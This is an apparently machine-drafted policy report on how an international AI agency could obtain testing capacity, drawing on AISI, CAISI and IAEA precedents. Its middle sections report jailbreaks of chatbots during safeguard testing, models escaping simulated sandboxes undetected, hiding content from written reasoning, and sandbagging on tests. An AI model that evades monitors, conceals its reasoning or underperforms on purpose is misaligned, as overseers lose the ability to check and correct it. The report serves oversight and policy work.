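# Where an international AI agency would get its testing capacity: its own laboratory, lent staff, private evaluators or national institutes

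## The question and the bodies that test AI today

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set standards for the most advanced AI models and check whether companies and states comply. As of December 2026 no such agency exists, though a group of national leaders has asked UN members to explore creating one. To check a model, the agency would need skilled people, large amounts of computing power and access to the model, and it would start with none of these. It could build its own laboratory, borrow experts from governments, rely on private testing organisations, or work through the government institutes that already test AI, and each option would make it dependent on a different party.

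### Models, tests and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it by performance, as a model that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models across many tasks. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adds danger to the definition, counting only broadly trained models with capabilities sufficient to pose risks to public safety. Nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until somebody has tested it, so a rule that covers only dangerous models requires testing before anyone can say whom it binds. Lawmakers have tended to use a proxy instead, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield,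 Martin and Barten, 2025) reports proposed treaty thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help an untrained person break into a company's network. The evaluator picks proxy tasks, decides which tools and instructions the model gets and how long it may run, scores the answers, and reads the transcripts for problems, such as a broken tool that made the model look weaker than it is. Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means getting the best performance the model is capable of. Scholefield and colleagues noted that changing the prompt alone can shift a score significantly. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and disagree. This is inconvenient for researchers, but it is a serious problem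 for an agency whose findings might delay a product.

Even a well-run evaluation supports only narrow conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, stated in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite that statement. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model is probably safe in one respect if it fails a test for that dangerous capability, but is not necessarily dangerous if it passes. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A failed test is reassuring only if the evaluator properly drew out what the model can do. So an agency could honestly report that a model scored below a given level on a given test under given settings, but not that the model is safe.

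It is also not entirely clear what a test should examine. Customers mostly use a system, which is a model plus the tools, filters and instructions that a company adds to it. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, government testers agreed that somebody should evaluate whole systems but had not settled how.

What a tester can do depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. With closed weights, the developer keeps them on its own servers and lets customers query the model over the internet. With open weights, the developer publishes them, and anyone with adequate hardware can download, run and alter the model. Running a model takes much less computing power than creating one, as Trager and colleagues pointed out, so a fairly modest laboratory could test an open model without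 asking permission. But that test would come after release, when nobody can recall the copies. Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it, whether or not the developer later publishes the weights.

Testers can have different degrees of access to a model. A tester with black-box access uses the model as an ordinary customer would and judges its outputs. White-box access lets the tester examine the inside of the model. Scholefield and colleagues describe the fullest white-box access as covering the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a model computes on its way to an answer), the gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would change its output) and permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can, for instance, try to remove its refusals and see what it would do for a thief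 who had stolen the weights. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box.

White-box access does not reveal a model's intentions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged existing techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably verifying those intentions to an outside party. Deeper access also exposes the developer to greater loss, since anyone who can copy the weights can reproduce the product.

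### Who tests now

Developers test their own models first. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have reported evaluations of dangerous capabilities in the documents that accompany their models. Developers know their models best, and some argue that this lets them elicit better performance than an outsider could. They also have an obvious interest in finding little danger, which is why the researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues reviewed want third parties involved.

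A small group of private evaluators supplies some of that outside view. As of early 2025 it included Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and VirtueAI. Their access has been growing. By September 2026 key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Those commitments do not settle what evaluators may examine or whether anyone else can use their findings.

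Governments have set up their own testers, usually called AI safety or security institutes. The best known are AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, which together evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it signed agreements with three more developers that include testing before release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the federal standards agency that housed the centre. The wider American framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had still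 not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Any plan to build an international system on national institutes has to account for how fast one can change, as the American institute has this year. By November the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and a second, informal overseer in a White House office, to which officials had recently been asked to report, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same wire story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Six months earlier, a newly appointed director had welcomed the agreements with developers as a way to scale up the work.

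The institutes already meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, when they met in San Diego and Britain became coordinator.

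NAAIMES is a forum that cannot order a test, demand access to a model or bind a member to a result. Its members hold workshops, have run some joint tests, and write guidance. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), their first best-practice document, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, advises third-party evaluators on setting objectives, keeping results comparable, eliciting capabilities and keeping logs. An agency could hardly compare results from different laboratories without such guidance. But the members remain national bodies with national instructions. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

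### What leaders and researchers have proposed

In September 2026 a group of national leaders issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission behind it. The United States and China were not among the signatories at launch. The leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators" who have enough access to assess risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region can get trusted evaluation. They also call for UN member states to "build on existing international mechanisms" and to "explore creating an international institution" that is "able to set standards,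 enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders never say who would do the testing. Qualified evaluators could be private firms, national institutes or international civil servants. Likewise, an agency could "enable verification" by having its own staff run the tests, by approving outside laboratories, or merely by keeping a secure room where states compare results.

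Verification also covers more than testing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defined it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and described four ways to do it: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the computing hardware, and protection for whistleblowers. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre without testing a model. But the last clause of the leaders' demand, convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold, requires somebody to measure the capability first, so an institution with that job needs a source of evaluations.

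Earlier proposals divided the work in more detail, but not completely. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketched four bodies: a commission to build scientific consensus, a governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to AI, and a safety project for research. They treated audits and evaluations as part of monitoring compliance, and left open whether the governance organisation would monitor independently or with industry groups. The safety project would get the computers, advanced models and leading researchers, so the people responsible for checking compliance would work for a different institution from those with the means to do it. Ho and colleagues doubted that even the safety project would get adequate access to models, and wondered whether it was worth taking safety researchers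 out of companies to staff it.

Trager and colleagues would leave most of the technical work to individual countries. Their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits each state's oversight of aviation but does not license airlines. Under the licensing scheme they outline, the developer or a third party would evaluate each model. Their main reason for relying on national regulators was that people who scrutinise the most advanced companies learn how those companies build their systems, and this knowledge could spread through an international staff. For states too small to maintain a regulator, the organisation would monitor firms directly on request and help arrange seconded experts. The agency's own testers would therefore work mostly in countries where nobody builds frontier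 models.

In their 2025 review, Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, under which an international network of national institutes would oversee model audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would have far more authority than they have in NAAIMES.

### Four designs and four yardsticks

Between them, these proposals and the practice of older international agencies suggest four ways to obtain testing capacity.

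- The agency runs its own laboratory. Its staff test models on computers that it owns or controls, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear samples in laboratories of its own.
- Governments second experts to the agency. The experts work under its direction for a period, while the governments that lend them usually go on paying their salaries.
- The agency accredits private evaluators. It formally recognises that a company or non-profit is competent to do specified tests, leaves the testing to them, and can withdraw the recognition.
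- National institutes do the testing as a network. Each institute tests the models it can reach, the others accept its results, and the agency coordinates.

This report compares the four sources of testing capacity on four criteria. One is the resources each source requires, which include money, scarce specialists and computing power, as well as anything governments or developers provide on the agency's behalf. A seconded expert may be free to the agency, for example, but the ministry that lent her has to do without her.

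A tester's independence from developers and its independence from states should be assessed separately, because a single score would hide how testers differ. A tester is independent of developers if it can deliver an unwelcome result without losing income, access or future work. It is independent of states if no government can choose its tests, soften its findings or block their publication. A private evaluator that depends on developers' fees may still be independent of states. The American institute, by contrast, is part of a government, needs developers' consent for access, and now has staff who answer informally to the White House.

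Speed means both how soon the agency could run its first credible test and how long it would then need to test each new model. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A laboratory that opens after years of negotiation might be well equipped to test models that are no longer very important.

Political feasibility is the likelihood that the states and developers whose cooperation an agency needs would accept the arrangement. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, which counts against any design that requires giving foreigners white-box access. Support for testing in general is easier to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan and that all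 three wanted independent testing and a US-led body. They differed over the US government's role, and a US-led body would differ from an institution created by UN member states.

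## What testing a frontier model requires, costs and takes

Testing a model would involve much the same work, from the first request to a published finding, whichever source of testing capacity an agency chose. Two kinds of control matter in that work. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to test it and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, model access, data and money that a test depends on. Broadly, most outside testers today have plenty of design authority but very little infrastructure authority.

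### From request to report

Suppose a developer has finished training a model but has not released it, and the agency wants to know whether the model could break into a company's network with little human help. To find out, the agency has to test the model as an agent, which means letting it run commands and use other software to pursue a goal over many steps.

The agency first needs access, which the developer controls. Developers usually share non-public information with outside assessors under bespoke contracts, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In the United States, where testing by CAISI is voluntary, a company can also withdraw at any time, as Sexton (2026) noted in *Check Before Launch*. Developers can be very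 selective about whom they give access. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the harm the model could do to the world's computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States allowed to test it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The agency would also have to negotiate what it sees once it has access. For the network test, it would want a copy of the model with the safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack a network if it refuses to try. AISI had such a copy of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). For a closed model, only the developer can supply one. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors much more, including access to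 training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. It is unclear how close even AISI comes to this. AISI describes its access to companies' development approaches as privileged, but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models.

A government can also take access away. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that, according to Sexton, effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. A foreign evaluator testing Fable 5 as an ordinary customer that week would presumably have had to stop.

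Next the agency has to build or choose its tests. AISI gives away many of its own tools, including Inspect, so software for running tests is easy to get, but good tasks are much harder to find. One of AISI's is a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Building such a task requires security specialists, and it loses much of its value if developers learn the details and train their models on it. Tests also become too easy as models improve. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for harder tests of hacking ability that keep pace with frontier systems (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

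Writing tests for some dangers requires secret knowledge. An evaluator cannot judge a model's instructions for making a weapon without knowing which instructions would work, and governments classify much of that knowledge. AISI recruits partly from British intelligence and works with the national security agencies. Sexton wants American testers to consult agencies that hold classified information, and expects private companies to have more trouble getting it than a government body would. An international agency would probably have even more trouble, because its staff would include citizens of rival states.

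The third step, elicitation, takes skilled people, time and permission to test aggressively. In one session that The New York Times watched, AISI's testers tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Both were tests of safeguards. In the network test, evaluators would spend most of their effort on the model's tools and instructions, to make sure that any failure is due to the difficulty of the task. A developer that limits how many queries a tester may send, or forbids automated attacks, weakens this step.

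Running the tests takes computing power, mainly because an agent's success depends partly on chance and evaluators have to repeat each test. A model that can complete a break-in on one attempt in twenty will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, and the evaluators may conclude that it cannot do the job. They need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The extra attempts are worth the expense because a criminal with a stolen copy could keep trying until one worked.

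Who supplies the computers depends on where the model's weights are. If the weights stay with the developer, the developer's machines run the model and the tester supplies the simulated network. The tester's secret tasks then pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle read them. If the weights are sent to the tester, the tester needs a site secure enough to prevent anyone from stealing them and to keep the model from getting out. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes recent occasions when AI systems did not behave as their developers intended, including one during AISI's own testing.

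The choice of scoring method can change a test's headline result. AISI told Claude Mythos 5.2 to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest of them, 45% of the attempts that the model carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, 凤凰网科技 reported. That figure excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused to try. If the refusals were spread evenly across the tests, counting them as failures would lower the figure to about 16%. The 45% figure is probably more useful to an agency assessing what a thief could do with the model, while 16% better suits one assessing how it behaves with ordinary customers. Whoever has design authority chooses the scoring method, ideally before anyone has seen the results.

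A second set of experts should then review the findings. Brundage and colleagues would also give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. Governments may want to review the report too, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers.

Publication is the last step, and testers often do not control it. AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, and the American institute no longer publishes its research. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators, with redacted versions for everyone else. They also warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it, and they propose that each finding expire once its main assumptions no longer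 hold. An agency's report would therefore need to state when its findings expire, as well as the date it was issued.

### Why testers need to see more than outputs

AISI's latest results weaken the argument that, because a break-in is observable, black-box access is enough for the network test. The results concern monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is typically a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works out what to do next. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report AISI published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that make monitoring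 possible. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

The most striking change is in how much models can work out without writing anything down. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them show any working. 凤凰网科技 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

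The sandbox results show a similar but less consistent trend. Mythos 5.2 scored 45%, while earlier models scored less than 15%. The newest model AISI tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32%. The monitor in this experiment saw only the agents' actions, not their reasoning, and it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated manoeuvres. AISI instructed the models to escape, so the experiment measures what they can do when asked and does not estimate how often they would try to escape in ordinary use.

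OpenAI's own research suggests that the problem will grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki 2026) found that better basic training and some architecture changes improve a model's unwritten reasoning, while later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. The company's researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. OpenAI has little to gain from exaggerating this, since its own safety arguments rely partly on reading models' written reasoning.

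Transcripts are becoming weaker evidence for outside testers. If a model fails the network test, the evaluator needs to know whether it lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may sandbag in response. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and they call for both better evaluations and secure third-party access. An evaluator who can study a model's activations, fine-tune it or compare it with earlier versions has other ways to check a suspicious failure.

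When a model is tested matters as much as how deeply it is tested. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer may have used the model internally for a long time, and the serious incident discussed in the paper began much earlier in development. Apollo Research proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as employees. It has a stake in this proposal because it is taking steps to become one. But AISI, which has no such business, also wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

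Even deep access has limits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board does not think today's tools for reading a model's internals can verify its intentions. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the first. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An agency that wanted better evidence than outsiders get today could therefore aim for the second level, though even that requires more trust from developers and probably a secure place to work.

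### What existing budgets pay for

AISI is the best available guide to what a serious testing body costs. It receives £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year, which pays for research into remedies as well as testing, and has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It can also mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, though it is unclear whether this comes out of the £66 million. The budget appears to exclude most computing power, since AISI separately lists priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure is the price of a national programme, not the value of what AISI uses. The New York Times's figure of £360 million is the government's total backing for the institute, not its yearly budget.

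The American figures are smaller and harder to reconcile. FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. That sum was part of $55 million for all of NIST's research and measurement work on AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to congressional appropriators. But IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Sexton gives the same figure but takes it from IFP, so it is not independent confirmation. The extra $5 million may come from elsewhere in NIST, though that is a guess. Even $15 million would employ only about 50 people at the pay rates used below, with nothing left for computers.

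IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its readiness tasks in the White House's AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year, but he has said the real need will be closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. Sexton wants at least that much. The most useful figures for an agency starting from nothing are in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo. It proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $67–155 million a year to run and another $155–275 million to set up. All these estimates come from advocates of a bigger budget, who have no reason to estimate low, but they are close to what Britain already spends.

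### Thirty evaluations a year

A simple formula separates the costs that an agency would have in any case from those that rise with each test:

yearly cost = fixed cost of staff and secure site + number of evaluations × (computing + specialist time)

The example assumes 30 evaluations a year. That would be a busy programme, since AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts just over 30 frontier systems studied in two years. The fixed cost covers only core staff, who design tests, maintain software, run security and negotiate with developers. Specialist time covers the evaluators who work on a particular model, so nobody's pay is counted twice.

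| Input | Amount | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 60 people at $300,000 = $18 million a year | Headcount assumed. Cost per person starts from the top AISI salary below senior leadership, £145,000 or about $195,000 (The New York Times), plus an assumed half for overheads, rounded up |
| Secure site, set-up | $155 million over ten years = $15.5 million a year | Lowest set-up cost from FAS; ten-year life assumed |
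| Secure site, upkeep | $5 million a year | Assumed |
| Computing | $0.5 million per evaluation | Assumed |
| Specialist time | Eight people for six weeks = $0.3 million per evaluation | Cost per person as above; team size and duration assumed |

The fixed cost is $38.5 million. Thirty evaluations at $0.8 million each add $24 million, for a total of $62.5 million a year, or about $2.1 million per evaluation. The agency would employ roughly 90 people, somewhat fewer than AISI. As a rough check, dividing AISI's current budget by 15 systems a year gives £4.4 million, or nearly $6 million, per system. AISI's figure should be higher, because the institute does a lot of research that the formula leaves out.

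The computing figure is the weakest. The budgets above give no cost per test, so the $0.5 million is based on a hypothetical test of a model working as an agent. The model attempts each of 200 tasks ten times with each of five combinations of tools and instructions. That makes 10,000 runs, which cost $500,000 at an assumed $50 each. If the evaluators instead ran each task 59 times with each combination, which would probably reveal a success that occurs once in twenty attempts, computing would rise to $2.95 million per evaluation and the agency's yearly cost to $136 million. Longer tasks or a more expensive model would have a similar effect. A sensible evaluator would in any case screen all the tasks cheaply and repeat only the worrying ones, which would keep the bill down.

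The fixed cost makes up about three-fifths of the total in the basic case, and the agency would have to pay it even if developers submitted few models. With ten evaluations a year, the total falls only to $46.5 million, so each evaluation costs more than twice as much as in the basic case. Member states would also have to provide the $155 million set-up money before the first test in the secure site, although the annual figures spread it over ten years.

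An agency could save money by giving up some control over its testing infrastructure. Without a secure site, its yearly cost would drop to $42 million, but it could study closed weights only on the developer's premises, if at all. If it kept the site and developers ran their models for it free of charge, it would save $15 million, but the developers would decide how many attempts it could make.

The sum also depends on the agency being able to hire. The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join it. An agency that had to match such offers, even for a few people, would spend much more than $300,000 on each. AISI can appeal to public service in a country where most of its staff already live, and it is unclear whether an international body could attract people as well.

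### How long an evaluation takes

The total time is likewise the sum of access delay, preparation, test run and review. Published evidence on each stage is thin, partly because the contracts are private, so every number of days below is an assumption. The first two columns describe an agency that has a standing agreement with the developer. In the third, the agency has to negotiate access and build a new set of tests.

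| Stage | Quick screen, access agreed | Full evaluation, access agreed | Full evaluation, nothing agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access delay | 1 day | 4 days | 45 days |
| Preparation | 1 day | 10 days | 30 days |
| Test run | 5 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Review | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| Total | 10 days | 42 days | 110 days |

In the slowest case, the test run takes only 14 of the 110 days. Faster computers would therefore save the agency little time, but a standing agreement and a ready set of tests would save it more than two months.

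AISI's record shows that a well-prepared tester can be quick. It released findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though the evaluation may have taken longer, since AISI may have had the model before the announcement. Public evidence on how long testers generally get before a release is hardly more precise than Apollo Research's "shortly before". If that means a week or two, there would be time for the quick screen but not the full evaluation.

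The pace of releases also limits what an agency can test. Frontier models ship on a timescale of months, as Sexton observed. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos in April 2026, and by 12 June the US government was already restricting a newer model, Fable 5. A 110-day evaluation begun on the day of the Mythos announcement would still have been under way on that date. An agency running thirty evaluations a year would also have several under way at once, on average between three and four if each took 42 days, or nine if each took 110. Releases tend to come at uneven intervals, so the agency would need spare evaluators for the busy months or would have to let some models wait.

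A speed limit on AI development proposed by Anthropic's chief executive would also give testers more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for American legislation that include the speed limit, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for internal AI research. Its main purpose is to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can keep up. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The restriction covers only research meant to make future models more capable, according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

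Critics mostly argue that the wait would slow AI progress too little. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock used an existing model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

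The proposal looks more useful as a window for testing. In the table, a full evaluation with access already agreed takes 42 days, which leaves 18 days of a 60-day wait. If the evaluators found a problem and the developer fixed it, repeating the test run and review would take another 28 days. Even if the fix itself took no time, the total would be 70 days, which fits only within a 90-day wait. Anthropic's 14 days allow only the quick screen, and an agency with nothing agreed in advance would overrun even the 90-day wait by nearly three weeks.

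The wait would help an agency only if evaluators could start testing when the wait began. It begins when training ends, and usually only the developer knows when that is. Evaluators embedded in the company would also know, and they would already have access. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. If an agency has no people inside the company, requiring developers to notify it when training ends might help it more than a longer wait would.

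## How the IAEA splits work between its own laboratories and national ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual example of an international body that does its own testing, analyses only some of the samples its inspectors collect. Its scientists analyse uranium and plutonium at the agency's own laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Government-run laboratories have analysed the rest for decades, largely at their governments' expense.

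The IAEA's safeguards are checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors collect two kinds of sample. Nuclear material samples are small amounts of a plant's uranium or plutonium, which show whether the state's accounts are right. Environmental samples are mostly dust wiped from surfaces, which can reveal material or activities that the state never declared. The IAEA analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples itself and sends most of the environmental samples to outside laboratories.

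### The route of a sample

The IAEA's *Revealing Facts Through Science for Nuclear Verification* explains how inspectors check whether a plant's barrels of uranium oxide contain as much uranium as the state has declared. They have a randomly chosen barrel weighed, and the plant's staff take a few grams from it while an inspector watches. Scientists at Seibersdorf weigh the sample again, measure what percentage of it is uranium, and work out the proportions of the different forms, or isotopes, of uranium, which largely determine whether the material could go into a weapon. They calculate how much uranium the barrel holds from the percentage and the barrel's weight, and the IAEA compares the result with the declaration. Inspectors can usually spot a missing barrel themselves, but they need the laboratory to catch somebody who removes a little uranium at a time.

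Inspectors improvised environmental sampling in Iraq in the 1990s. Bombing had destroyed a nuclear facility, so they wiped the remains with cotton towels, which picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Inspectors now carry a sealed kit, prepared in a clean room at Seibersdorf, with two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and bags. They wipe surfaces at several places in a facility and seal the swipes for transport. The instruments that examine the dust can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*.

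Staff at Seibersdorf relabel the swipes to remove the country and place of collection. They screen each swipe for radioactivity and for its main elements, then send it for analysis at Seibersdorf or in a national laboratory. According to an IAEA (2012) fact sheet, samples of nuclear material also travel under anonymous bar codes, and the scientists who analyse them do not know which country they came from. To check the accuracy of national laboratories, the IAEA includes unidentified control swipes among the real ones it sends them. A government laboratory that wanted to protect an ally would have to guess which swipe came from the ally's plant, and if it guessed wrong, it might falsify the result for a control.

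The results go back to the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, where evaluators compare them statistically with the operator's figures. According to Deron and Wenzel's *Safeguards analytical services* (1986), the comparison feeds into a statement to the state concerned and an annual report to the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency. National laboratories supply measurements and do not rule on whether a state has complied. The IAEA thus keeps most of the design authority over all its samples, although it agrees the sampling procedure with the operator and the state. It has infrastructure authority over only some of the samples.

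### Who analyses what

The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf can handle no more than 20% of the environmental samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, a paper by three IAEA officials (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). The rest go to the NWAL, which then had 25 laboratories in twelve states plus the European Commission.

In 2023 the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples. At least four-fifths of them, or 480, were left for the network to analyse, about 19 for each of its 25 laboratories. The laboratories that do this work must average more than that, because some members do other work. The Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States, for instance, has qualified for nuclear material analysis and for support work such as reference materials, according to its *Network of Analytical Laboratories*.

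Inspectors also collected 565 samples of nuclear material that year. If the IAEA analysed all of those and 120 environmental samples, it handled about 59% of the year's 1,165 samples itself. The 41% analysed by other laboratories included most of the evidence that could expose a secret programme. So the IAEA can check a state's own figures almost entirely by itself, but it depends heavily on governments when it looks for what a state has left out.

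By August 2025 the network had grown to 26 laboratories, in thirteen states and the European Commission. China, Russia and the United States all have laboratories in it, but neither China nor Russia belongs to NAAIMES, the network of AI institutes. SRNL counts seven American laboratories, more than a quarter of the network, with six run for the Department of Energy and one by the armed forces. One of Britain's two is at Aldermaston, where the British nuclear weapons programme is based. Experts in tracing weapons material tend to work close to weapons programmes, much as experts in testing AI tend to work close to the companies that build it.

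Member states run and pay for the network, and the IAEA gets the results at nominal cost, according to *Accomplishing the Mission* (Kuno, Vogt and colleagues, 2018). It is hard to tell how much this saves the agency. UKNNL (2026), the British national laboratory that administers the country's safeguards support, values that support at over £5 million between 2021 and 2024, but this covers more than 35 tasks, not only sample analysis. Britain analysed just 22 environmental swipes in 2015–16, according to the UK government's *UK Nuclear Safeguards Support Programme report*. Governments also lend the IAEA experts free of charge.

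The IAEA planned to use national laboratories from early on, rather than turning to them after its own had failed. When the first laboratory built for safeguards at Seibersdorf was newly finished in the 1970s, Clark, of the agency's safeguards department, expected it to have about 15 scientists and to work in a network with several national laboratories. By 1986 the network stretched across the Cold War divide, from Oak Ridge in Tennessee to Prague and Bombay. The chemical weapons inspectorate also relies on outside laboratories, as the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains.

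### Why the IAEA wanted laboratories of its own

The IAEA's reason for paying for laboratories is not obvious if governments will analyse samples for almost nothing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, gave a reason in June 2003, at a Board meeting about Iran's failures to report nuclear activities. The agency was waiting for environmental sample results from Iran, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the major power blocs, had raised a question about the laboratories. ElBaradei's reply suggests that the group was worried about how few countries did the analysis.

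Laboratories able to analyse single particles cost millions of dollars, and ElBaradei (2003) did not dispute that very few countries had them. He promised to keep expanding the network and to see whether the IAEA could help some developing countries improve their laboratories. He added that Seibersdorf was helping "to ensure Agency independence and quality assurance".

ElBaradei did not suggest that Seibersdorf could replace the national laboratories, and two decades later it still could not. But with a laboratory that can analyse even a fifth of its swipes, an agency can keep a contentious sample in-house, repeat a result it doubts, and employ people who know enough to notice when a national laboratory has done poor work. Officials have continued to present the laboratories this way. Kuno and colleagues, all IAEA staff, called independent analysis a "cornerstone" of the agency's verification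 work.

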